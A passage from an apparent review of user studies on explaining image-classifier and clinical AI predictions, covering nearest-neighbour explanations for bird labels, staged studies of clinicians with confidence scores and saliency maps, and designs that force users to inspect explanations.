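Five photographs of one species can only help a user judge how well that species fits, so she may never learn that another fits better. *PCNN* uses probable-class nearest neighbours, which show one photograph from each of several species that the classifier ranks as likely. If the label is "Caspian tern", the user sees the closest Caspian tern beside the closest examples of other candidates, such as the elegant tern, and can judge which one the input most resembles.

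The bird classifier used in the study ranked the true species first on 85.9% of the test images and among its first five choices on 97.5%. When its first choice was wrong, the true species was therefore among the next four about 82% of the time, since (97.5 − 85.9) ÷ (100 − 85.9) = 0.82. Plain neighbours never include the true species when the label is wrong.

The same photographs can correct the classifier itself. A second network compares the input with the closest photograph from each of the ten likeliest species and estimates whether the two show the same species. The system multiplies this estimate by the classifier's score. For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the calculation went like this:

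| Candidate | Classifier's score | Same species? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The lazuli bunting moves from third place to first. Across the test images, this raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%.

The researchers recruited lay volunteers at their own institution for the user study and had them judge labels from the improved system. Each person judged 30 images from a pool of 300 correctly labelled and 300 wrongly labelled birds. One group saw five photographs of the predicted species, and the other saw one photograph of each of the five most likely species. The group sizes are 33 and 27 in the text but 35 and 25 in the appendix. The totals of 990 and 810 answers match 33 and 27 people giving 30 answers each. According to the appendix, the interface hid the class scores, but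 the sample screens there show the score of the predicted label.

| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| $d'$ | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Part of the 10-point gain is due to chance, because the first group saw more wrong labels than right ones (525 against 465) and was bad at catching wrong labels. If both groups had seen equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the gap would have been about 8 points. Here $d'$ also rises, which suggests that the alternatives helped people tell right labels from wrong ones as well as making them stricter. But the rise of 0.24 is less than twice its standard error of roughly 0.14, so this result is tentative.

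*PCNN* somewhat overstates the case against plain neighbours when it cites the 2022 study. It reports that users accepted 81.5% of wrong bird labels, but that figure covers all labels. Users accepted 66.8% of the wrong ones.

### Letting users redirect the classifier

A user who suspects that the classifier relied on the wrong part of a photograph might want it to use a different part. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let users select patches of the input, rerun CHM-Corr on those patches alone, and see the new label and its neighbours. In one example, the classifier labelled a cardinal "summer tanager" when it used only the bird's body, but "cardinal" once the user included the beak.

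The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original label was right. Those with the interactive version reran the classifier 1.93 times per image on average. This is direct evidence that people will ask for more information when they can, though the researchers do not say whether participants did so more often when confidence scores were low.

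The extra looking did not measurably improve accuracy, which was 73.57% with the interactive version and 72.68% with fixed explanations (p = 0.749). Users caught about 60% of the errors with either version. The spread between sessions means the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6.5.

Users responded to whether a label survived their changes. They accepted 91% of correct labels that survived but only 75% of those that did not. They rejected 53% of wrong labels that survived and 65% of wrong labels that the classifier eventually corrected. These averages imply that roughly a quarter of the correct labels changed, compared with between half and three quarters of the wrong ones, so a change was evidence against a label. But someone who rejected every label that changed and accepted the rest would have been right about 64% to 73% of the time, no better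 than users did with fixed explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two reasons for the result. First, the birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier rarely needed redirecting. Second, if the true species is missing from the 50 photographs the classifier starts with, no selection of patches can lead it to the right label. In one case, as a user made changes, the classifier gave a chipping sparrow four labels in turn, all wrong.

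### Typical examples instead of close ones

A more recent experiment drops the requirement that the examples resemble the input. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, returned to the unfamiliar Kannada digits of their 2022 study. Their method first builds a prototype $P_c$ for each digit by taking the median of every pixel across the training images. It then scores each training image $N$ of the predicted digit by its distance from the prototype in the regions that matter most for that digit:

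$$L(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \left\| M^i \odot (N - P_c) \right\|^2$$

Each mask $M^i$ equals 1 inside an important region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation. The input does not appear in this formula, so the user sees typical examples of the predicted digit and has to judge whether the input is one.

Ninety-eight people each judged 36 labels, half of them wrong, with either typical examples or ordinary neighbours. Those shown typical examples judged 70% of the labels correctly and took 12.9 seconds per label, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the other group. They rated wrong labels as less likely to be correct (2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) but rated correct labels almost the same (4.33 against 4.35). We would expect this pattern if they were better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, and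 not just stricter. But they did not find the examples more helpful or trust the system more than the other group did.

The result also counts against variety as the explanation for the 2022 findings. The typical examples varied less than the ordinary neighbours in their distance from the prototype, yet people caught more errors with them. A likelier reason is that choosing typical examples excludes an atypical "4" that happens to look like the input. However, the experiment had no group without examples, and clean digits on a plain background are much simpler than images of birds in trees.

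### What the user has to be able to see

Even well-chosen photographs help only users who can spot the relevant difference. According to the 2022 appendices, CHM-Corr users wrongly accepted the label "loggerhead shrike" for great grey shrikes 20 times with the boxes and 19 times without them. For California gulls labelled "western gull", the count was 15 in both groups. These are each group's most frequent confusions, and the paper does not list how often each pair appeared, but they show that marking matching parts can leave two species just as hard to tell apart.

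A box around matching parts shows where two photographs are alike, but someone deciding between two gulls needs to know where the species differ. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the automatically chosen patches with parts that bird guides use, such as the beak, the tail and the right wing, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%. The patches most useful to the classifier are evidently not always the ones a birdwatcher would check, and some of them lie outside the bird. None of these studies tested boxes that mark the distinguishing feature on photographs of both candidate species.

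### When most labels are right

All of these tests used far more wrong labels than users would see in practice. Weighting each group's results by its classifier's accuracy on ordinary bird photographs gives a rough estimate of everyday performance.

| Study and explanation | Accepting every label | Users' estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no explanation | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| 2022, plain neighbours | 85.5% | 87.1% |
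| 2022, CHM-Corr with boxes | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| *PCNN*, five from the predicted species | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| *PCNN*, one from each of five species | 88.6% | 76.3% |

The ranking reverses when errors are rare. Plain neighbours then look best in the 2022 study because their users accepted nearly every correct label, and the users who caught the most errors come last in both studies. But people would probably become less strict if they noticed that errors were rare, so the true differences may be smaller.

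Which explanation is worth consulting thus depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. If 15 of every 100 labels are wrong, moving from plain neighbours to CHM-Corr with boxes catches about 3 more errors but rejects about 9 more correct labels. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about three times as harmful as a needless rejection. If the two were equally harmful, the change would be worthwhile only where at least a third of the labels are wrong. A designer could therefore show alternatives or matching parts only for doubtful labels, provided the confidence scores identify those labels reliably.

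A stronger classifier would change these figures. If only 5 labels in 100 were wrong, a missed error would have to be about ten times as harmful as a needless rejection. The remaining errors might also be the hardest to see, because a classifier that no longer confuses an ibex with a parachute may still confuse two species of tern. The user studies described here all used convolutional networks. None tested a vision-language model, which might point the user to the right feature by describing how two species differ.

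## What explanations add for clinicians who already have an AI prediction

In the bird studies, each person saw one kind of screen, and researchers compared groups. Medical researchers often use a staged design, in which the same clinicians read images without AI, then with the AI's prediction, then with an explanation added. This lets researchers compare each clinician's readings across stages, which helps when they can recruit only a few specialists. They can also separate what the prediction adds to the clinician's reading from what the explanation adds to the prediction.

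### What the last step measures

Suppose clinicians are right on 60% of images alone, 72% with a prediction and 76% once they also see an explanation. It is tempting to credit the explanation with the last four points, but the change between the last two stages can have three parts:

$$A_3 - A_2 = e + s + t$$

$A_2$ and $A_3$ are the accuracies at the second and third stages, and $e$ is the effect of the explanation. If the confidence score first appears at the third stage, $s$ is its effect. The last term, $t$, covers everything that changes with time, such as practice, memory of the images and fatigue.

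Showing the score at the second stage removes $s$. Researchers can control for $t$ by randomising the order of the stages or having a second group repeat the second stage. If that group improved from 72% to 75% without an explanation, the explanation would account for one percentage point of improvement instead of four.

Like other studies with staged designs, these can't show when clinicians would have chosen to consult the explanation. Breaking down the gain in accuracy by confidence score would offer a clue, but none of the studies below does so in its main results.

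### Marked regions in photographs of the retina

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed six ophthalmologists an AI's confidence score before adding its explanation. The ophthalmologists judged whether photographs of the retina showed diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes. Each stage of the study used 60 photographs, divided equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The AI was right on 15 of every 20 photographs. In the second stage, the ophthalmologists saw the AI's label and confidence score. In the third, they also saw up to 12 boxes around suspicious regions.

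The classifier examines small overlapping patches of the photograph, 33 pixels wide, and gives each one a number, $a_i$, for how strongly it suggests disease. It then averages these numbers over all $N$ patches:

$$z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

Softmax turns the result into the confidence score. The boxes mark the patches with the highest values, so they show evidence that went directly into the score, whereas Grad-CAM produces its map afterwards. In a separate check on 65 photographs, 96% of the boxes contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked. The figure was 78% for mild disease.

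The table gives the ophthalmologists' results. The figures for moderate disease are calculated from the other accuracies.

| | Alone | With label and score | With boxes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
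| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Own confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Accuracy rose by 17.5 points between the first stage and the last, but 14.7 of those points came with the label and score. The boxes added 2.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3. With the boxes, the ophthalmologists gave 10 more right answers out of 360: 14 more on mild disease, three fewer on healthy eyes and one fewer on moderate disease. They had done worst on mild disease when working alone, so the boxes may have helped most where they needed help. However, even the 11.7-point gain on mild disease could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

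The effect on reading time is clearer. The ophthalmologists took about a quarter less time with the boxes than with only the label and score, presumably because they spent less time searching for small lesions. Explanations can therefore reduce effort as well as add to it. But Djoumessi and colleagues do not report randomising the order of the stages or leaving a break between them, so practice may account for some of the saving. Readers were no faster in the second stage than in the first, which is some evidence against a practice effect, but the label and score also gave them more to look at, which could have hidden one.

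The ophthalmologists may have read faster because they used the boxes to check the AI's answer, or because they looked less carefully at the rest of the photograph. Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on photographs that the AI had misjudged, but with only 90 such readings per stage, they could have missed a moderate drop. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the study and had marked lesions on photographs from the same test set, so other ophthalmologists might use the boxes differently.

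### Scores and tumour locations in breast ultrasound

A study of breast cancer diagnosis separated the score from the label as well. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images alone and then ten at each of four stages with AI:

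1. The AI's label.
2. The label and a probability for each of the three categories.
3. The same information and the tumour's estimated location.
4. The same information, with high-confidence and low-confidence estimates of the location.

The clinicians went through the stages in this order, so the effects of added information are hard to separate from those of practice. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), a companion paper on the experiment, reports that more explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy.

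More information did not make the task feel significantly more or less demanding. The average rating of mental demand was 1.71 with the label alone. It was 0.04 lower when probabilities were added, 0.18 lower with the tumour's location and 0.11 lower at the last stage. Stress was 1.07 with the label alone and significantly higher, by 0.39, when the location appeared. But it had already risen by 0.21 with the probabilities, so the location itself may have added only about 0.18.

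The researchers also compared images with high scores (90% or more) and images with low scores against the label-only stage. Trust and agreement are on five-point scales, and accuracy is the share of correct answers.

| Change from label only | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
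| Diagnosis time | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

When the score was low, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer. They may have read the score and then looked more carefully, but images with low scores were probably also harder, and clinicians might have hesitated over them even without seeing a score. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust, but the increase was small and not significant.

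Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led to overreliance, which reduced accuracy, but the published accuracy figures are probably misprinted. Dividing each change by the z-value that matches its p-value gives its standard error. For trust, agreement and time, the standard errors for low and high scores are nearly equal, but for accuracy they are 0.208 and 0.006. Swapping the two accuracy p-values changes these standard errors to 0.037 and 0.036.

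If the p-values are in the wrong columns, accuracy fell significantly at low scores, perhaps because those images were harder, and the evidence for overreliance disappears. If the changes are in the wrong columns instead, accuracy fell by 8.7 points at high scores, much more than the published drop, and the evidence for overreliance remains.

### Named features of melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports on 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, who completed three stages at least two weeks apart. They judged the same set of about 15 magnified skin images at each stage, though nobody told them the images were repeated.

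At the second stage, the clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis. At the third, the AI also named features such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" and outlined them on the image. The display described the evidence for these features as strong if the AI's calibrated score exceeded 0.7 and weak otherwise. The clinicians therefore received the explanation and the first sign of the AI's certainty together, so $s$ in the equation above is not zero and can't be separated from $e$ in this study.

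Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when explanations were added. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. The 2025 eye-tracking study described earlier found a somewhat larger gain with similar explanations.

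The clinicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10, and Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised it by 12.25%. But if we combine the published figures for certain and uncertain AI diagnoses, the average rating rose only 3.5%, from 7.52 without explanations to 7.78 with them. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes on individual images, which exaggerates increases. If one rating goes from 4 to 8 and another from 8 to 4, the changes are +100% and −50%, an average of +25%, although the average rating is still 6. Trust in the AI's diagnoses reportedly increased by 17.52%, but its average also rose only about 3.5%, from 6.72 to 6.95.

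The AI's certainty seems to have made little difference to the clinicians' confidence or trust. At the third stage, their confidence averaged 7.69 when the AI was uncertain and 7.82 when it was certain. They had already been 0.07 points more confident about the images in the certain group before seeing the AI's certainty, so displaying it seems to have widened the gap by only about 0.06 points. Trust was practically identical for certain and uncertain diagnoses. The AI's certainty was shown as a phrase, and the clinicians might have responded more strongly to a number.

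Another result suggests why they trusted the AI more. At the first stage, clinicians had marked the features that supported their own diagnosis. When they and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, they trusted it somewhat more if its explanation cited the same features (correlation 0.23), but the correlation was slightly negative when both diagnosed a harmless mole. People may find an explanation reassuring because it repeats their own reasons, but that reassurance is misplaced if they and the AI have misread the same feature.

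### Saliency maps and written explanations

Two other studies randomised the order in which clinicians saw the explanations. Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, tested 17 ophthalmologists training to be retina specialists. Each read 15 photographs alone, then 30 more that switched at random between two screens. One screen showed only the AI's answer, and the other added a confidence bar and a heatmap.

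With the answer alone, the trainees identified 93.3% of the patients who needed a referral and 89.3% of those who did not. With the confidence bar and heatmap added, these figures fell to 91.5% and 79.0%. The second drop is a little over twice its standard error if we treat all answers as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study is small. Practice can't easily explain the drop, because both screens appeared throughout the same session. Some trainees said the heatmaps were useful but the confidence bar was confusing. Noriega and colleagues always showed the two together, so they can't tell which one led the trainees to refer more patients who didn't need it.

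*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency maps with written explanations. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays, though most had not specialised in radiology. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They judged 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Each participant saw the four conditions in a random order and believed that each used a different AI.

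The screen did not show a confidence score, but the AI had learned to write explanations from radiology reports, so its wording could express certainty or doubt. Kayser and colleagues measured accuracy, time and how useful participants found each explanation. They also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was medically correct.

Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people given only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those given saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. The AI was wrong on 30% of the images, so a 7.3-point loss on these reduces overall accuracy by about 2.2 points. A gain of about 3 points on the other 70% would cancel this out, so a written explanation can make people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate overall.

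The content of the explanations also mattered. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation insightful if it is relatively accurate when the AI is right, or relatively inaccurate when the AI is wrong. In these cases, participants who saw both a text explanation and a saliency map were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only the text and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only the map. In the opposite cases, participants with saliency maps were 4.9 points less accurate than those without any explanation. Users can't consult only the insightful explanations, because recognising them requires knowing whether the AI is right.

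Participants nevertheless preferred the written explanations, ranking them first on average and maps last, below no explanation. They also judged the AI with maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. Average time per image rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The retina readers had worked faster with boxes, but they were looking for small lesions and went through the stages in a fixed order. Kayser and colleagues also asked after each image how useful the explanation was, partly to make people engage with it, so participants may have read more closely than they would at work.

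### Accuracy and felt confidence

The table compares the last step across the five experiments. For the breast study, it covers the information added after the score, and for the chest X-ray study, it uses the suggestion alone as the baseline.

| Study and participants | Score shown first? | What was added | Accuracy | Trust, confidence or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djoumessi and colleagues: 6 ophthalmologists | Yes | Boxes around suspicious regions | 75.8% to 78.6%, within chance | Own confidence 3.7 to 3.6, not significant |
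| Rezaeian and colleagues: 28 breast cancer clinicians | Yes | Tumour location, then confidence in the location | No consistent improvement | No consistent improvement in trust |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024): 116 clinicians | No, it came with the explanation | Named and outlined features, strength of evidence | 72.3% to 73.2%, not significant | Own confidence and trust both rose |
| Noriega and colleagues: 17 trainee retina specialists | No, it came with the explanation | Confidence bar and heatmap | Fell, mainly through needless referrals | Not measured |
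| Kayser and colleagues: 85 doctors and students | No score | Saliency map, text or both | No significant overall difference | Text preferred, maps ranked last |

None of the five studies provides good evidence that explanations improve overall accuracy when clinicians already have the AI's answer. The retina study comes closest to isolating an explanation's effect, but it had only six readers, so it could easily have missed a useful gain.

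Clinicians' confidence did not rise and fall with their accuracy. Over the three stages of the retina study, accuracy rose by 17.5 points while the ophthalmologists' confidence fell slightly. In the melanoma study, the last step raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy. A hospital that chose between screens by asking doctors how confident they felt might therefore not pick the one that made them most accurate.

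People may also become more confident just from repeating a task. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a three-stage experiment in which clinicians estimated gestational age. Their confidence rose across the stages, but the explanations did not significantly change their trust in the AI or how much they relied on it. At the last stage, participants who found the explanations helpful gave more high and low confidence ratings and fewer middling ones. The researchers suggest that these participants used the explanations to adjust their confidence case by case, while the others may have felt more confident because they were doing the task a third time.

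More varied ratings help only if confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. Researchers could measure this as

$$D = \bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ are a clinician's average confidence in right and wrong diagnoses. If an explanation raises both from 7 to 8, $D$ remains zero, and the clinician is no better at knowing which cases need a second opinion. If it raises the first to 8 and lowers the second to 5, $D$ becomes 3, and she can send the doubtful cases to a colleague even if her own accuracy has not changed.

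The published averages in the melanoma study don't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, so we can't calculate $D$. The study does report that clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.126), but it is not evidence that the explanations made clinicians doubt the AI when they should have.

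## Errors missed when explanations are read only in doubt

People who follow the confidence-first strategy save effort by stopping their inspection when the score is high. They therefore never check confident errors, which are wrong labels with high scores. The number of errors they miss by skipping explanations depends on how many of the classifier's wrong labels have high scores, and how many of those they would have caught by reading the explanations.

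### How many errors go unexamined

For a range of thresholds, the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues gives the share of ordinary photographs that score at or above the threshold, $X$, and the classifier's accuracy on them, $a$. If $E$ is the classifier's overall error rate, a user who consults the explanation only below the threshold leaves this share of the errors unexamined:

$$U = \frac{X (1 - a)}{E}$$

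The softmax classifier, ResNet-50, mislabels 16.86% of ImageNet photographs. It gives 57.63% of all photographs a confidence score of 90% or more, and 2.35% of those labels are wrong. These confident errors make up 1.35% of all photographs, or 8% of the errors. With a threshold of 45%, 88.50% of photographs score high enough and 10.85% of their labels are wrong, so the confident errors make up 9.60% of all photographs, or 57% of the errors. The bird classifier has an overall error rate of 14.17%. It gives 71.88% of all bird photographs a score of 90% or more, and 3.63% of those labels are wrong, so its confident errors make up 2.61% of bird photographs, or 18% of its errors.

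| User consults the explanation below | ImageNet: explanations consulted | ImageNet: errors unexamined | Birds: explanations consulted | Birds: errors unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 11.5% | 57% | 4.0% | 81% |
| 65% | 23.4% | 30% | 12.3% | 51% |
| 80% | 33.2% | 16% | 20.6% | 31% |
| 90% | 42.4% | 8% | 28.1% | 18% |
| 95% | 52.6% | 4% | 38.9% | 10% |

A user who reads explanations only for labels that score below the 90% threshold skips 58 of every 100 explanations on ImageNet and 72 of every 100 on birds. On ImageNet, 63% of the labels that score below 45% are wrong. Between 45% and 90%, about one label in four is wrong. Above 90%, the user would have to open about 43 explanations to come across one wrong label.

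Users who don't read an explanation can still catch a wrong label by looking at the photograph. In the 2022 experiment, users without explanations judged 652 ImageNet labels that scored 90% or more, of which 71 were wrong. They made 53 mistakes in total, so they must have rejected at least 18 of the wrong labels. With birds, users without explanations made 205 mistakes on 935 labels that scored 90% or more, compared with the 186 they would have made by accepting every label. Seeing the photograph alone evidently did little to help these users catch high-scoring wrong labels for birds.

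### Scores that hide more errors

Poor calibration makes the problem worse because users base their threshold on the displayed score. If every score now at 80% or above were displayed as 90% or above, a user with a 90% threshold would leave 16% of the ImageNet errors unexamined instead of 8%. For birds, the share would rise from 18% to 31%.

Users may not notice what a number measures. In an experiment with questions about photographs, *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed some users a rating of how faithfully an explanation described the image, and showed others the same rating labelled "AI confidence". Accuracy and overreliance were nearly the same under either label.

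Classifiers make more errors on images unlike their training photographs. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified only 24.1% of black-and-white sketches correctly. They do not report its confidence scores on the sketches, but if 8% of the errors again scored 90% or more, a user would leave about 6 errors unexamined per 100 images, compared with 1.4 on ordinary photographs. The figure could be lower if sketches tended to get low scores, or higher if the scores became less reliable.

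Someone who alters an image to deceive a classifier can aim for a high confidence score as well as a wrong label. One attack in the 2022 study pastes a small patch onto photographs to push ResNet-50 towards the label "toaster", which lowers the model's accuracy from 76.1% to 55.0%. A person who sees a hen labelled "toaster" can reject the label without an explanation. An attack is more dangerous when the false label looks plausible, as it often did for the altered dog photographs.

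### Whether looking would have helped

Skipping an explanation lets an error through only if the explanation would have exposed it. Of every 100 ImageNet photographs, about 56 receive a correct label with a confidence score of 90% or more, and 1.35 receive a wrong label with a score that high. If explanations exposed a third of those wrong labels, as in the earlier cost-benefit example, a user who read every explanation would correct 0.45 more errors per 100 photographs than one who read them only for scores below 90%. Reading every explanation would bring no net gain if it also led the user to reject 0.8% of the high-scoring correct labels.

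The corresponding limit for birds is about 1.3%. In the 2022 experiment, the boxes around matching parts led users to reject about 7 more of every 100 correct bird labels. That is several times the limit, although the figure covers all confidence scores and users might be less easily swayed when the score is high.

Checking explanations also takes time. At 4 seconds per explanation, finding one confident error on ImageNet would take about 3 minutes, and correcting one would take about 8.5 minutes if two in three explanations failed to reveal the error. That could be worthwhile for images of tumours, but not for holiday photographs.

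An explanation can also make a confident error more convincing, as similar photographs of the wrong species did. Its benefit may depend on how much easier it makes checking the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Similar photographs may reduce the effort enough when the choice is between a lorikeet and a bee eater, but not when it is between two species of gull.

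A suggestion can override expert judgement even without a useful explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. After a run of correct answers, users may stop checking even without a high confidence score.

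### Changing when people look

When a screen shows the label, confidence score and explanation together, the user chooses what to look at first, so she can read a score of 95% and move on without reading the explanation. She is more likely to do this if the explanation is behind a button while the label and score stay visible. If the button hides the label and score too, she has to decide whether she wants help before she knows how confident the AI is.

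Another option is to withhold the AI's answer and confidence score until the user has given her own answer. If the AI then disagrees with her, she has a reason to read the explanation that doesn't depend on the score. A user who doesn't know the category can only guess, though, and may abandon her guess without reading the explanation.

Compulsory inspection keeps the answer buttons locked until the user opens the explanation. This ensures that the explanation is displayed, but not that the user reads it. To limit the effort, a designer could require inspection for only a random tenth of the high-scoring labels. This would catch few of the errors with high confidence scores, but it could reveal that they had become more common.

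Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several of these arrangements using photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

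The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. A user could therefore catch an error by noticing that the list left out the rice on the plate. There were six screens:

- One had no AI.
- One showed the suggestion and explanation at once.
- One did the same and added the AI's confidence, but only when the AI was uncertain.
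- One hid the suggestion and explanation behind a button.
- One showed them after the user had answered, and let the user change the answer.
- One showed them after a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues call the button, the answer-first screen and the wait cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick judgement and prompt people to think. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Each person answered 12 scored questions on each of two screens, and the AI was wrong on three questions per screen. The table combines results for the two screens that showed the explanation immediately and, separately, for the three forcing screens. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

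| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing screens more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing screens and 72% when the explanation was shown at once. If that difference is real, forcing improves overall accuracy in this task only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

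Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing screens significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. However, participants who trusted or liked their screen more did worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefit also depended partly on need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient.

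The three forcing screens did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best. They also delayed the AI's suggestion along with its explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from people studying the meal for themselves. None of the screens made anyone inspect the explanation.

### Newer tests of answering first

The knee X-ray experiment in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* comes closer to image classification. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis, once without AI and once with it, at least four weeks apart. In the AI session, they also had to fill in a checklist of the features they saw in the X-ray before giving their first answer.

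The checklist did not make participants more accurate. Their first answers in the AI session were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 59 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Their final answers still agreed with about half of the AI's wrong labels.

These figures use the image collection's official labels. A panel of radiologists later judged 23 of the 50 X-rays to be indeterminate. On the other 27, scored by the panel's labels, students corrected 61 wrong answers and changed 40 correct answers to wrong ones, a gain of only 1.5 points. Every student answered before seeing the AI's output, so the experiment can't show whether answering first protected them from the AI's errors.

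Answering first may even make people agree with the AI more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's evidence, while six other physicians worked with the AI throughout. The five who answered first ended up agreeing with it more. The groups were very small and differed in experience, and the task was general diagnosis, so this is only weak evidence that answering first may not keep people's judgment independent.

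People sometimes revise an early answer for reasons other than a second look at the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents said they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. These reasons are self-reported, but they suggest that the AI often reassured them without prompting a closer look.

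*AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) presents a bird-identification design in which users request an explanation by hovering over a feature's name, and a dot then marks that feature on the photograph. This study was exploratory and used mock-ups, so it does not show whether people would hover over features of a bird the AI had confidently mislabelled.

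### When the machine applies the threshold

A system can apply the confidence-first rule itself by accepting labels above a threshold and passing the others to a person. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the results of such automatic hand-over by recombining answers from the 2022 experiment. If people are right on a share $h$ of the labels they receive, the team's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{team}} = X a + (1 - X) h$$

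At a 65% threshold on ImageNet, this gives 0.7657 × 93.36% + 0.2343 × 80.50% = 90.35%. The table shows results for people using ResNet-50 without explanations.

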